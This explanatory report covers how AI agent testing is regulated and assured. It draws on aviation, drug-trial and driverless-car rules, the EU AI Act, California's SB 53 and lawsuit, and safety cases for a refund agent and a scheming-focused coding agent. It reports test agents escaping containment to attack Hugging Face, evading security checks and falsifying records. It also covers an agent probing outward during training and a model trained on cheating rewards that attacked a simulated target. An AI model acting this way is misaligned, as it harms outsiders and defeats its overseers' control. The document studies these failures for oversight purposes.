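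Even so, the case for the stricter standards is strong. The delays lasted weeks and mainly affected organisations that wanted the results, whereas Hugging Face, the security company and the open-source maintainer had to deal with the consequences of tests they had no say in. Most of the new rules also don't interfere with measuring hacking ability. An agent's score on a solvable task doesn't depend on whether it could have reached a stranger's server, and tasks that were accidentally impossible were already making the results worse.

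### Freedoms that survive

Researchers can still switch off the classifiers when they measure hacking ability, and Anthropic and its outside partners have resumed such tests. They can study unreleased models, set tasks that agents nearly always fail, and report a single success as proof that a task is possible. An agent in a properly sealed test doesn't need to be reliable. Protection can also vary with what the agent could reach. A shop that tests its refund agent on old requests, with a fake payment service and no live passwords, has little need for monitors that inspect every token.

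Internet access is still possible, but only as an exception. Anthropic will consider allowing it when an outside party tests an unreleased model, if both Anthropic and the tester can reliably detect and stop an agent that goes beyond its permitted targets. OpenAI bars direct access for high-risk work, but some of that work can use a controlled service that supplies stored copies of web pages.

Researchers can even build dangerous models on purpose without putting outside organisations at risk. Anthropic trained one on 80 flawed environments that rewarded cheating, to see what it would learn. It then tested this model in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face incident. Another language model made up the result of every tool call, so no command reached a real system. The model trained in the flawed environments attacked the simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs, while the eight ordinary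 Claude models tested never did. This is useful evidence that rewarding cheating in training can lead to such attacks.

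## Rules that separate testing from approved use

OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI wrote their new testing rules themselves, after their agents had acted against outsiders. Older industries also have to test dangerous products before anyone knows whether they are safe. In aviation, medicine and driving, a prototype doesn't have to meet the standard for a finished product, but testers have separate rules or guidance on protecting people during tests.

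### Experimental aircraft

A manufacturer can't show that a new aircraft is safe without flying it, and in the United States an aircraft needs a certificate to fly. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) therefore issues experimental certificates for specific purposes, such as research or showing that a design meets the regulations. For research flights, the applicant describes the experiment, estimates how many flights or hours it will take and names the area where it will happen.

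The FAA lets experimental aircraft fly without certifying that they are safe, but it sets limits that keep people away from them. Flight tests must take place over open water or sparsely populated land with light air traffic. The pilot must stay within an assigned area until the aircraft has proved controllable, may not carry paying passengers, and must tell anyone on board that the aircraft is experimental. These limits give people on the ground some protection even if the aircraft fails completely, while the test pilot knowingly accepts a risk.

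Before selling the aircraft for ordinary use, the manufacturer needs a type certificate for the design. To get one, it must show through analysis, ground tests and flight tests that the design meets detailed rules on matters such as structure and control. Most new designs must also fly at least 150 hours to show they work reliably, or 300 hours if they have a new type of turbine engine. By the rule of three, even 300 hours without a failure would show only that the failure rate is probably below about 1 in 100 hours, so most of the evidence for aviation's much stricter targets has to come from elsewhere. Once the design is certified, each aircraft built to it can receive a standard airworthiness certificate. The FAA makes these decisions but delegates much of the checking to manufacturers' own staff.

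### Trials of medicines

In a drug trial, the people most at risk are the volunteers. Before giving anyone a first dose in the United States, a company sends its laboratory and animal results and its trial plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA then has 30 days to block the trial before it starts. A separate ethics board must also approve the plan. Volunteers must normally give informed consent and can leave at any time.

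Drug trials expose more people as evidence accumulates. Phase 1 mainly tests safety and dosage, usually in 20 to 80 people. Phase 2 tests for signs that the drug works and involves up to several hundred patients. Phase 3 involves several hundred to several thousand. To sell the drug, the company needs substantial evidence from well-controlled studies that the drug works for a stated use, and the FDA has to conclude that its benefits outweigh its risks.

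Companies also have to report problems during the trials, even for drugs that have never been on sale and may never be. They have 15 days to tell the FDA about a serious and unexpected suspected reaction, or seven days if it is fatal or life-threatening.

In 2006, six healthy volunteers in a London trial that regulators had approved suffered organ failure after their first dose of an antibody called TGN1412. The dose was about 500 times smaller than one that had appeared safe in animals. The researchers had dosed the volunteers minutes apart, so all six had received the drug before the first reactions were clear. European guidance now recommends leaving time between the first volunteers' doses. An AI developer could similarly run a few agents in a new test environment before running a thousand.

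### Road tests and driverless cars

Self-driving cars have separate voluntary standards for testing and for unsupervised use. SAE J3018, from the engineering society SAE International, gives guidance on testing prototypes on public roads with a trained driver ready to take over, including how companies choose, train and supervise these drivers. UL 4600, first published in 2020 by the standards body now called UL Standards & Engagement, covers vehicles that operate without a human driver's supervision. It calls for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe for its stated use, and for an independent assessment of that argument. It doesn't set a required mileage or crash rate.

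When a self-driving car is tested on the road, its software is unfinished, so the safety of passers-by and other drivers depends mainly on the test driver. Koopman and Osyk argued in 2019 that a safety case for road testing should therefore focus on whether the driver can notice a problem and intervene in time. Before removing the driver, the company needs evidence that the vehicle is safe on its own.

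Neither standard gives a regulator the decision to move from testing to deployment, so local law determines who decides. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and public deployment. US federal law has no equivalent approval and relies on manufacturers to certify that their vehicles meet the general safety standards.

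### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object at different times. Each time the classification changed, it discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it didn't predict that she would cross the car's path. It identified an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact, then delayed its response for a second because engineers had added a delay to prevent needless hard braking.

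Uber had also disabled the car's built-in Volvo automatic braking so that it and Uber's self-driving system wouldn't interfere with each other. In Volvo's later simulations, the braking system prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

The test driver was the only remaining safeguard, and she had been looking at her phone. Uber had reduced its crews from two people to one a few months earlier, and its managers rarely checked the recordings from cameras inside the cars. The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its inadequate supervision of drivers, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

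A standard for finished driverless cars would have been little help here, because everyone knew the software was unfinished. The test needed other protections, such as a second crew member, regular checks on drivers and a braking system that still worked. Both Uber in this test and OpenAI in its July tests had a technical reason for switching off a safeguard, but neither made sure the remaining ones were strong enough to replace it.

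### Research exemptions in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act exempts systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research. It also exempts research, testing and development before a product goes on the market or into service, but this second exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions.

The Act has detailed rules, similar to those for medical trials, for real-world tests of high-risk systems in listed areas such as hiring, education and credit. The provider must submit a plan to a national authority for approval, which can be automatic after 30 days in some countries. A test can last six months and can be extended once for six more. Participants normally have to give informed consent and can withdraw. The provider must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. The provider must also report serious incidents and fix the problem, or else suspend or end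 the test.

They would not cover a pilot of the refund agent, because customer service isn't on the list. The shop would have to tell customers they were dealing with an AI, but the Act wouldn't require it to get their consent to take part in a trial.

The Act's main requirements for high-risk systems also do not apply yet. The Act took effect in stages from February 2025, and its rules for general-purpose models began to apply that August. The high-risk requirements were due in August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

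OpenAI's July tests don't fit the Act's definition of real-world testing either, which covers temporary tests of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. OpenAI meant to keep its agents inside a laboratory, but they got out. A rule that depends on where the developer intended to run a test offers little protection against an escape.

The Act also requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that this duty begins when a model goes on the market, and the model behind most of the attack never did. But about 5% of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. A regulator could argue that OpenAI had to report those agents' part in the attack, although it's unclear whether the duty covers a released model when its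 developer runs it in an internal test with safeguards removed. Requiring a report on 5% of the agents in a joint attack but not the other 95% would make little sense as safety policy.

It is also unclear whether the Act covers internal deployment. An explanatory passage in the Act excludes models used for purely internal processes, if those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A developer that uses an unreleased model to write the code for its public products might not qualify for the exclusion.

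### SB 53 and internal use

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, goes further than the EU's rules on internal use. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including risk from using their own models internally. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of that risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. These summaries are confidential.

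The law sets no standard that a model has to meet. According to the California Assembly's committee analysis, developers only have to describe whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, meaning those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. They must follow what they publish, and the penalties for not doing so give them a reason to promise less. The law firm O'Melveny notes that violations can cost up to $1 million each. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026) describes an early dispute over this duty, in which a watchdog accused OpenAI of not following its own framework and OpenAI denied it.

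OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it publishes to comply with SB 53, applies to models the company has deployed externally. It covers internally deployed models only "in some cases", for risks from getting around oversight. It's doubtful whether the framework covers a research model still being tested, because SB 53 refers to "internal use" but doesn't specify whether a training run or a capability test counts.

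Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident. According to the text of the law on Counsel Stack, the report must state whether the incident involved internal use, so legislators expected some reports about unreleased models. But the law recognises only four kinds of critical incident.

| Critical safety incident under SB 53 | The Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|
| Access to or theft of a model's weights (the learned numbers that define it) that results in death or injury | No known injury |
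| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Far below 50 deaths or $1 billion |
| Loss of control that causes death or injury | Control lost, but no known injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The fourth kind comes closest. Agents evaded OpenAI's security checks, and some falsified their records. ExploitGym was meant to provoke hacking, but not deception of OpenAI. The developer makes the first judgment on the remaining question, whether the behaviour showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

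The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, citing Politico, reports that the incident fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules and that OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily. Hugging Face had already announced the break-in, so the public would have learned of the attack without OpenAI's disclosure, but perhaps not who was responsible.

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that he believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. Before training a model, developers would have needed a safety plan and a way to shut the model down, so the bill's protections would not have depended on a release.

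*OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047, called in August 2026 for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards". A summary by the digital-wallet company Cobo says OpenAI's proposals included monitoring models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. That would close much of the gap for models under test. *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026) notes that New York and Illinois have also passed laws on safety frameworks and incident reports. A change in California alone might therefore leave developers with different duties in each state.

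### NIST's agent standards

The federal government has focused on helping businesses adopt agents. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes three lines of work: industry-led standards, open protocols that let agents work with other systems, and research on agents' security and identity.

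The early steps were consultations. NIST took comments on agent security until 9 March and on a paper about agent identity and permissions until 2 April. It also planned listening sessions in April with the finance, health care and education sectors. The law firm Pillsbury says the security questions covered human supervision, testing, logging and change management.

The resulting guidelines will be voluntary, according to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). They could still matter if large customers write them into contracts or bank supervisors start to expect them. Pillsbury considers this possible because NIST's earlier frameworks have had similar influence. A widely used standard for agents' permissions might have prevented the deletion at PocketOS, where a token for managing web addresses could also delete a database. But none of the three lines of work covers containing an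 unreleased model in a developer's own laboratory.

### California's lawsuit

No specific rule clearly applied, so California used much older laws. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI under the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. Neither law depends on whether a model has been released.

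The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying it tested its models under strict control. According to the complaint, OpenAI "deliberately omits or removes" safeguards while training and experimenting with models.

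The last allegation is weak by itself, since testers have to switch off some safeguards to measure what a model can do. It is much stronger combined with the others, because a company that deliberately removes one protection has more reason to check the rest, and OpenAI had warnings in May and June.

According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. Some may have been trivial, but outsiders can't easily judge how serious they were, and the attorney general alleges that OpenAI refused to provide detailed information about all of them. A duty to report every serious event during testing, like the one for drug trials, would have prevented much of this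 dispute.

OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit singles the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports that OpenAI has published (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Similar failures at other developers suggest a need for general rules, but they don't show that OpenAI took reasonable care. Punishing the company that published the most about its failures could discourage others from publishing anything, which is another reason to make reporting compulsory.

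The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total $400,000. They could be far larger if it counted every customer who was misled. The request for court-ordered changes probably matters more, because such an order could set the first legally binding standard for how OpenAI tests its agents. However, a contested case can take years.

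California can act much faster against a company that tests driverless cars than against OpenAI, which needs no permit to run a test. On 2 October 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet in San Francisco. The Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days later, partly because it said the company had misrepresented safety information. It could do this because Cruise needed the state's permission to operate.

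### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's own rules had a similar gap. Under the 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's main policy on severe risks, OpenAI could not release a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until safeguards had sufficiently reduced the risk. Only a "Critical" rating required safeguards during development, even if OpenAI planned no release. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published on 1 September, calls Astra the first model to be rated Critical for cybersecurity. The models that attacked Hugging Face in July had therefore not received that rating, so the framework had not required safeguards against cybersecurity risks during their development.

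In August, OpenAI said it would change the framework to bring its safeguards together "across training and deployment". Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that most of the old framework dated from 2023. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model, and described full safety cases as a long-term aim. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, so OpenAI's proposal would apply the method earlier than usual.

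OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into three stages. The table is based on the detailed account in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Alignment here means making a model behave as its developer intends.

| Stage | What the model can reach | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated systems without internet access | Isolation and monitoring |
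| Internal deployment | The internet, staff chat, source code and internal infrastructure | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | Many more users, tasks and settings | Alignment, classifiers and investigation of misuse |

OpenAI's reasoning for the research stage is close to the FAA's. OpenAI says it can't yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm, so it depends on isolation while a model is still in training. A central system can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researcher's own program has no stop function.

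If the monitoring system detects that a model has reached the internet, security staff are alerted and the work stops automatically. The response was slower on 20 September, when an agent in training sent questions to an outside chatbot through a flaw in the system that looks up internet addresses. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours. OpenAI's August rules gave staff 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent layers of blocking.

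Moving a model from research to internal deployment greatly increases risk, because the model can then affect the systems OpenAI uses to build its products. Before that step, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around restrictions, partly by replaying records of its staff's work with Codex. Every move to a new stage requires a safety review of both the model and its safeguards.

OpenAI conducts that review itself. Its internal Safety Advisory Group can examine decisions at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes inviting Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce to examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. These assessments should give OpenAI better evidence, and ignoring the results might embarrass it, but they aren't equivalent to an FAA or FDA decision because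 OpenAI still decides whether it may continue.

### Agents, aircraft and drugs

One objection to borrowing these regimes is that they suit products that stay the same. A tablet sold today has the same active ingredient as the one in the trial, and an airline flies an aircraft on known kinds of routes. An agent's developer may replace the model every few months, so a two-year approval would often apply to a model that nobody used any more. Users can also ask a general-purpose agent to do almost anything.

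Regulators have procedures for changes to aircraft and drugs after approval. The FAA treats a design change as minor if it has no appreciable effect on airworthiness, and requires a new type certificate if the change is so extensive that the whole design must be investigated again. But it can be hard to tell which changes matter. Boeing made a flight-control function called MCAS much more powerful during development of the 737 MAX, and the FAA did not fully understand the change when it certified the aircraft. Two crashes linked to MCAS killed 346 people. The effect of changing an agent's language model is even harder to predict, so developers should treat such a change as major until tests show otherwise.

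US medical-device law is more flexible. Since 2022, it has let manufacturers get advance approval for a plan that lists future changes and the tests each must pass. The shop using the refund agent could turn its release stages into such a plan. It would then not need a new decision about the rules each time it reworded an instruction or switched to a new model.

Open-ended use is a more serious difficulty. A drug's approval for one illness is meaningful because the trials tested it on that illness. Similarly, the refund agent has one job, a short list of tools and a $100 limit, so a regulator or customer could ask for evidence about that job. But nobody could test a general-purpose coding agent on every task people give it. UL 4600 suggests a partial answer, since its safety cases cover a vehicle within stated operating conditions. For a coding agent, those conditions could specify what it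 may access and which actions need approval, even if they couldn't list its tasks. Doctors can prescribe approved drugs for untested uses, but they have professional training and legal duties that most users of an agent don't.

Both objections are weak when applied to rules for testing. An experimental certificate allows the design to change, because designs change most during testing. It requires a boundary, someone monitoring the test, and a way to protect outsiders if the prototype fails, but not a full list of uses. A sealed computing environment is fairly similar to a test area over open water. One approved environment could serve thousands of runs with changing models, as long as those models were not much more capable than the ones it was designed to hold.

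The comparison with aircraft is also weaker because agents, unlike aircraft, can look for a way out of their test area, and OpenAI's agents found several. A boundary that contains one model may not contain its successor, so somebody has to retest it with the strongest model available, as OpenAI now does. Agents can also cause harm before formal testing begins, whereas an unfinished aircraft can't take off. On 8 May, an agent tried to leave OpenAI's environment during ordinary training. Rules for AI testing would therefore have to apply from the first training run in which a capable model can use tools.

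## Building a safety case for a production agent

A shop preparing to release its refund agent might have a proof about the payment code, thousands of test results and a plan for staged release. Somebody still has to judge whether all this makes the agent safe enough. A safety case sets out the reasoning behind that judgement so that others can check it. The UL 4600 standard for driverless cars already requires a safety case, but engineers have much less experience writing them for agents.

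### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case begins with a top claim, a statement about the system that is either true or false. Engineers divide this claim into narrower sub-claims and explain why they establish it. The lowest sub-claims rest directly on evidence, such as test results or a proof. Anyone who doubts the conclusion can point to the exact step they reject. A "defeater" is a reason that, if true, would undermine a claim.

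Assurance 2.0 (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) is a stricter version of this method in which each step should be deductive wherever possible, meaning that the conclusion must be true if the sub-claims are. Suppose the shop argues that its losses will be small because the agent will rarely approve a wrong refund. This doesn't follow if the agent can also lose money by issuing gift cards. The shop has to add a side claim that refunds are the only way the agent can lose money, and support it by checking every tool. If it can't do that yet, the gap stays visible in the case.

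Evidence should be much more likely to appear if the claim is true than if it is false. One measure of this, for evidence e and claim c, is

weight = [P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)].

A weight near 1 means strong support, and a weight near 0 means the evidence barely distinguishes the claim from its opposite. Suppose a safe refund agent approves a wrong refund on 1 request in 10,000 and an unsafe one does so on 1 in 500. A run of 100 requests with no wrong refunds has a weight of only 0.09, because the unsafe agent would also produce such a run 82% of the time. A run of 3,000 has a weight of 0.99.

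People rarely know these probabilities, so Bloomfield and Rushby mostly prefer rough judgements such as "low" and "high". Asking the question is useful even without numbers. In one of their examples, engineers had validated the program that grades their tests, but only on the previous version of the system, and the requirements had changed slightly since then. The validation couldn't show whether the program graded tests of the new requirements correctly, so Bloomfield and Rushby gave it no weight. A shop that changed its returns policy after validating its grader would have the same problem.

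An undercutting defeater shows that the evidence for a claim is inadequate, while a rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a log of a payment to a stranger. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), the team must refute each defeater or overcome it by changing the system or the argument. The team can also accept a remaining doubt if it does so openly, but the case is incomplete until every defeater has been addressed. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes three perspectives on a case: the positive argument, the objections to it and the doubts that remain.

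Teams need help finding defeaters, because people who have built a case tend to look for reasons to believe it. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) classifies defeaters from published cases, which gives reviewers a list to start from. Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest asking a second team to write a countercase, an argument that the system is unsafe. Writing a countercase is easier than writing the safety case, because it needs only one strong defeater.

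Even a safety case with no known flaw can leave a lot of doubt, because small doubts about its claims add up. If a case depends on ten claims, each held with 95% confidence, adding the ten 5% doubts gives a cautious estimate of only 50% confidence in the whole case.

### Why older practice fits agents poorly

Safety cases come from industries such as nuclear power and rail, where engineers design a system to a specification, list the ways it could fail and then leave it largely unchanged. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains why AI systems don't fit this pattern. Developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it, so nobody can list all the hazards in advance. Many tasks have no agreed right answer to test against. Frequent changes to the model, instructions and tools also cause problems for safety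 cases, as they do for approvals modelled on those for aircraft and drugs.

Lee and colleagues accept that traditional safety cases already deal with probabilities, human operators and changing conditions. With an AI system, however, much more of the uncertainty remains after release. An agent's safety case therefore has to state when it stops being valid.

A review of 112 studies classifies the claims, arguments and evidence used in safety cases. An absolute claim states that a system is acceptably safe, while a marginal claim states only that it is no less safe than something else. A constrained claim applies within stated limits, such as text requests from employees. A capability-limited claim relies on something the system can't or won't do, because software prevents it, the model lacks the ability, or the model refuses. For the refund agent, a constrained claim backed by limits in software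 is the easiest to defend.

Their taxonomy has seven families of evidence. The examples and weaknesses in the table apply them to the refund agent.

| Evidence | Example for the refund agent | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | 3,000 requests without a wrong refund | Tricks that nobody tried |
| Comparison | Fewer wrong refunds than staff approved | Whether the staff's error rate was acceptable |
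| Risk model | Expected losses, calculated from error rates | Anything missing from the inputs |
| Expert judgement | A list of likely scams from the fraud team | How often each will occur |
| Formal proof | The payment code never pays a new card | Whether that is the right rule |
| Operational data | Random checks of live refunds | Behaviour after the next update |
| Model internals | Signs that the model treats customers' text as instructions | How often this leads to a wrong refund |

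Lee and colleagues' own case study shows how weak a marginal claim can be. A government pilot replaced one of two human reviewers of tenders with an AI model. Nobody knew the correct scores, so the claim was that a person and the AI were at least as reliable together as two people. On 200 synthetic tenders, the human-AI pair was inconsistent 2.8% of the time and the human pair 3.0%. The gap is less than one tender, so it isn't evidence of an improvement. Two reviewers who share a bias can also agree and both be wrong. The pilot's designers reduced this risk by not training the model on past decisions.

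Many of the 112 studies didn't define an acceptable level of risk, and many didn't record how independent, recent or reproducible their evidence was. At most 10% linked their claims to monitoring after release.

### A case for the refund agent

The shop can avoid these weaknesses by making its claim narrow and measurable. All the figures in this example are illustrative. Before seeing any test results, the finance director decides how much the shop can afford to lose, and the team writes this top claim:

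> In the three months after release, the agent will cost the shop no more than $40,000 in refunds that its returns policy doesn't allow.

The operating envelope covers refunds of up to $100 to the card used for the purchase, for at most 10,000 requests a day from logged-in customers. It also fixes the model, the instructions and the tools. The agent can't issue gift cards or see home addresses. The shop sets a separate target for how often the agent refuses valid requests.

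| Part | Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | No refund exceeds $100 or goes to another card, and refunds for goods not yet returned total at most $20,000 in any 24 hours | A proof about the payment code, and a check that no tool can pay out money another way |
| Error rate | The agent approves a wrong refund on fewer than 1 request in 1,000 | 3,000 requests in shadow running without a wrong refund |
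| Detection | A separate check stops at least 90% of wrong refunds during a one-day hold | 29 planted wrong refunds, all caught |
| Recovery | Staff can stop the agent within ten minutes and cancel any refund still on hold | Timed drills, including one at night |

The $20,000 cap covers only early refunds because the payment code can compare later ones with the warehouse's records. On a normal day, the agent would approve at most ten wrong refunds and the check would miss at most one of them, so the shop would lose at most $100. Over 90 days, the loss would be at most $9,000, which is below $40,000.

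The first defeater is that the 3,000 requests came almost entirely from honest customers. A gang with a trick that fooled both the agent and the check could take $20,000 a day, or $1.8 million in three months. More requests from honest customers wouldn't rule this out, so the shop has to change the system. The agent now stops when early refunds reach the cap, and stays stopped until the finance director restarts it. One such attack now costs at most $20,000, which brings the expected total to $29,000.

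A patient thief could stay below the cap by taking ten $100 refunds a day. If staff check a random 1% of refunds, they will take about ten days on average to find one of the thief's, by which time the thief will have about $10,000. Detection could take much longer by chance, so the shop records this as a remaining doubt.

The second defeater is direct evidence against a sub-claim. Staff collect 40 real mistakes made by earlier versions of the agent, and the check catches only 28 of them. The planted mistakes were evidently too easy to catch. If the check misses 30% of wrong refunds, ordinary losses could reach $300 a day, or $27,000 in three months, and one attack would bring the total to $47,000.

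The finance director had to choose the tolerable loss first so that the team could not solve this problem simply by raising it to $50,000. The team instead extends the shadow run to 9,000 requests without an error, enough to support an error rate below 1 in 3,000 with 95% confidence. It also lowers the claimed detection rate from 90% to 50%, which 28 catches out of 40 support with more than 99% confidence. Ordinary losses should then be at most $15,000, or $35,000 with one attack. Adding the remaining 5% and 1% chances of error gives at least 94% confidence that both rates hold, provided that the requests and mistakes resemble those in live use.

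These changes would reopen the case:

| Change | What the shop has to reconsider |
|---|---|
| A new model, scaffold or set of instructions | The error-rate and detection tests |
| A new tool | Whether refunds are still the only way to lose money |
| A higher refund limit or more requests | The loss calculation and the cap |
| A new returns policy | The grader, and then the error-rate test |
| Early refunds reach the daily cap | The whole case, while the agent is stopped |
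| Five wrong refunds in the random checks | The error-rate and detection claims |
| Three months pass | The whole case, using live records |

The threshold of five is based on staff checking 100 completed requests a day, or 9,000 in three months. At the claimed rates, they would find one or two wrong refunds on average. They would find five or more less than 2% of the time, so finding that many would be a good reason to doubt the claims.

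### The RobotCorp trial

Higher stakes make such a case much harder to complete. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial from August 2026 involving RobotCorp, a fictional company whose robots work alongside people in places such as car factories. Its chief executive wants software developers to use a coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5. Four people played safety experts and decision-makers for 12 weeks, supported by a team leader and the method's developer.

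RobotCorp's top claim was that the agent had less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months. Unacceptable harm meant a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty, at any time during the life of the products containing the agent's code. The team focused on scheming, which means secretly pursuing a goal that conflicts with the company's intentions.

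The main protection was a set of controls on the agent's code. Every change would have to match an approved request, and several automated tools would check it in an environment that the agent couldn't alter. Another check would look for harmful code split across several innocent-looking changes. Two people would review safety-related changes, at first without seeing the agent's explanation, in case it misled them. If a check confirmed scheming, RobotCorp would suspend the agent and withdraw its work. As a second layer, physical limits on the robots would apply whatever the code did.

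None of the code controls had been tested, and the team listed the evidence for each one as "To be gathered", so the case couldn't support deployment. The team changed the decision to whether RobotCorp should pay to build and test the controls, with deployment to be decided later. For that purpose, it was enough to show that the planned work could lead to a convincing case if it succeeded, because funding it by mistake would waste money, whereas deploying by mistake could kill somebody.

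Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that nobody compared the cost of the controls with the expected gain in productivity, so even the argument for funding was incomplete. The risk figures also had gaps. Human malice and honest mistakes by the agent accounted for three quarters of the permitted risk, and the team left both to separate safety cases outside the project. The remaining quarter was for scheming, which could cause harm through the robots' code or direct attacks on RobotCorp's systems. The team assigned that entire quarter to the robots' code, leaving nothing for direct attacks.

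RobotCorp also couldn't establish its top claim by running the agent and waiting. Each clean three-month period would count as one trial, so the rule of three would require about 7,500 years of operation. RobotCorp would instead have to test the individual controls and give good reasons to think that they wouldn't all fail together.

The safety case also had to stay valid through updates. After any change to its model, scaffold or permissions, RobotCorp's agent could propose code but could not add it to the product until the agent had passed the tests again.

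### What the decision-maker has to understand

RobotCorp's decision-maker was its head of product development, who had to understand the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision itself, and why RobotCorp was considering it instead of alternatives such as better training for its programmers. The decision-maker had to be able to explain each of these, reason about it, predict the effects of a change, find weaknesses and propose revisions.

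The team wrote tests of these abilities. In one, an expert plants errors in a plausible analysis of the system, and the decision-maker has to find them. In another, the decision-maker explains the risks in one page to a production-line operator, who then has to answer basic questions about them. In a third, the decision-maker has to say what would happen if RobotCorp halved the number of people overseeing the agent. Someone who had read only the summary would probably do badly on all three.

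Decision-makers don't have to understand everything themselves, but the method requires them to list what they don't understand and whether the decision depends on it. If it does, they must learn it, justify relying on an expert who understands it, or not make the decision.

The participant considering the decision didn't understand at all where the 1 in 10,000 figure came from or what a delay would cost, and recorded that the decision depended on both. Relying on an expert wouldn't have helped with the figure, because the case didn't show how it was derived.

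Barrett and colleagues showed that such tests can be written, but nobody took them, so the study doesn't show that people who pass them make better decisions. Each participant also prepared the tests for only one of the four subjects, whereas a real decision-maker would have to cover all four. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the method was useful because it led the team to change the system and the decision. That is plausible, but the method's developer is one of them, and no second team worked on the same problem with an ordinary safety case.

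### Buying a model without a component safety case

RobotCorp's team had hoped to build on a safety case that Google DeepMind published for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. DeepMind argued that the model couldn't cause severe harm by scheming. To do so, the model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled person and situational awareness, meaning an understanding of its own circumstances and of how people monitor it. Tests suggested that it didn't have both.

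The safety case was little use to a customer. It covered Google's internal use and relied partly on Google's own oversight, which RobotCorp wouldn't get with the model. External reviewers had assumed that "severe harm" meant more than $1 billion, 100 times RobotCorp's limit. The case also had unresolved defeaters.

Makers of safety-critical components in other industries give their customers much more safety information than AI developers do. Under the industrial standard IEC 61508, a component comes with a safety manual, and standards for cars and railways have similar requirements. Barrett and colleagues say AI developers don't currently provide component safety cases that customers can use. They want developers to publish the equivalent of a safety manual, with the conditions under which a safety claim holds, the known ways a model fails, and test results tied to a specific version.

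Without one, the shop may not know which tricks already worked in the supplier's tests, or which of its own results an update makes obsolete. The shop can still rely on its payment limits. RobotCorp has a harder task, because harmful code might look normal and stay in a robot for years.

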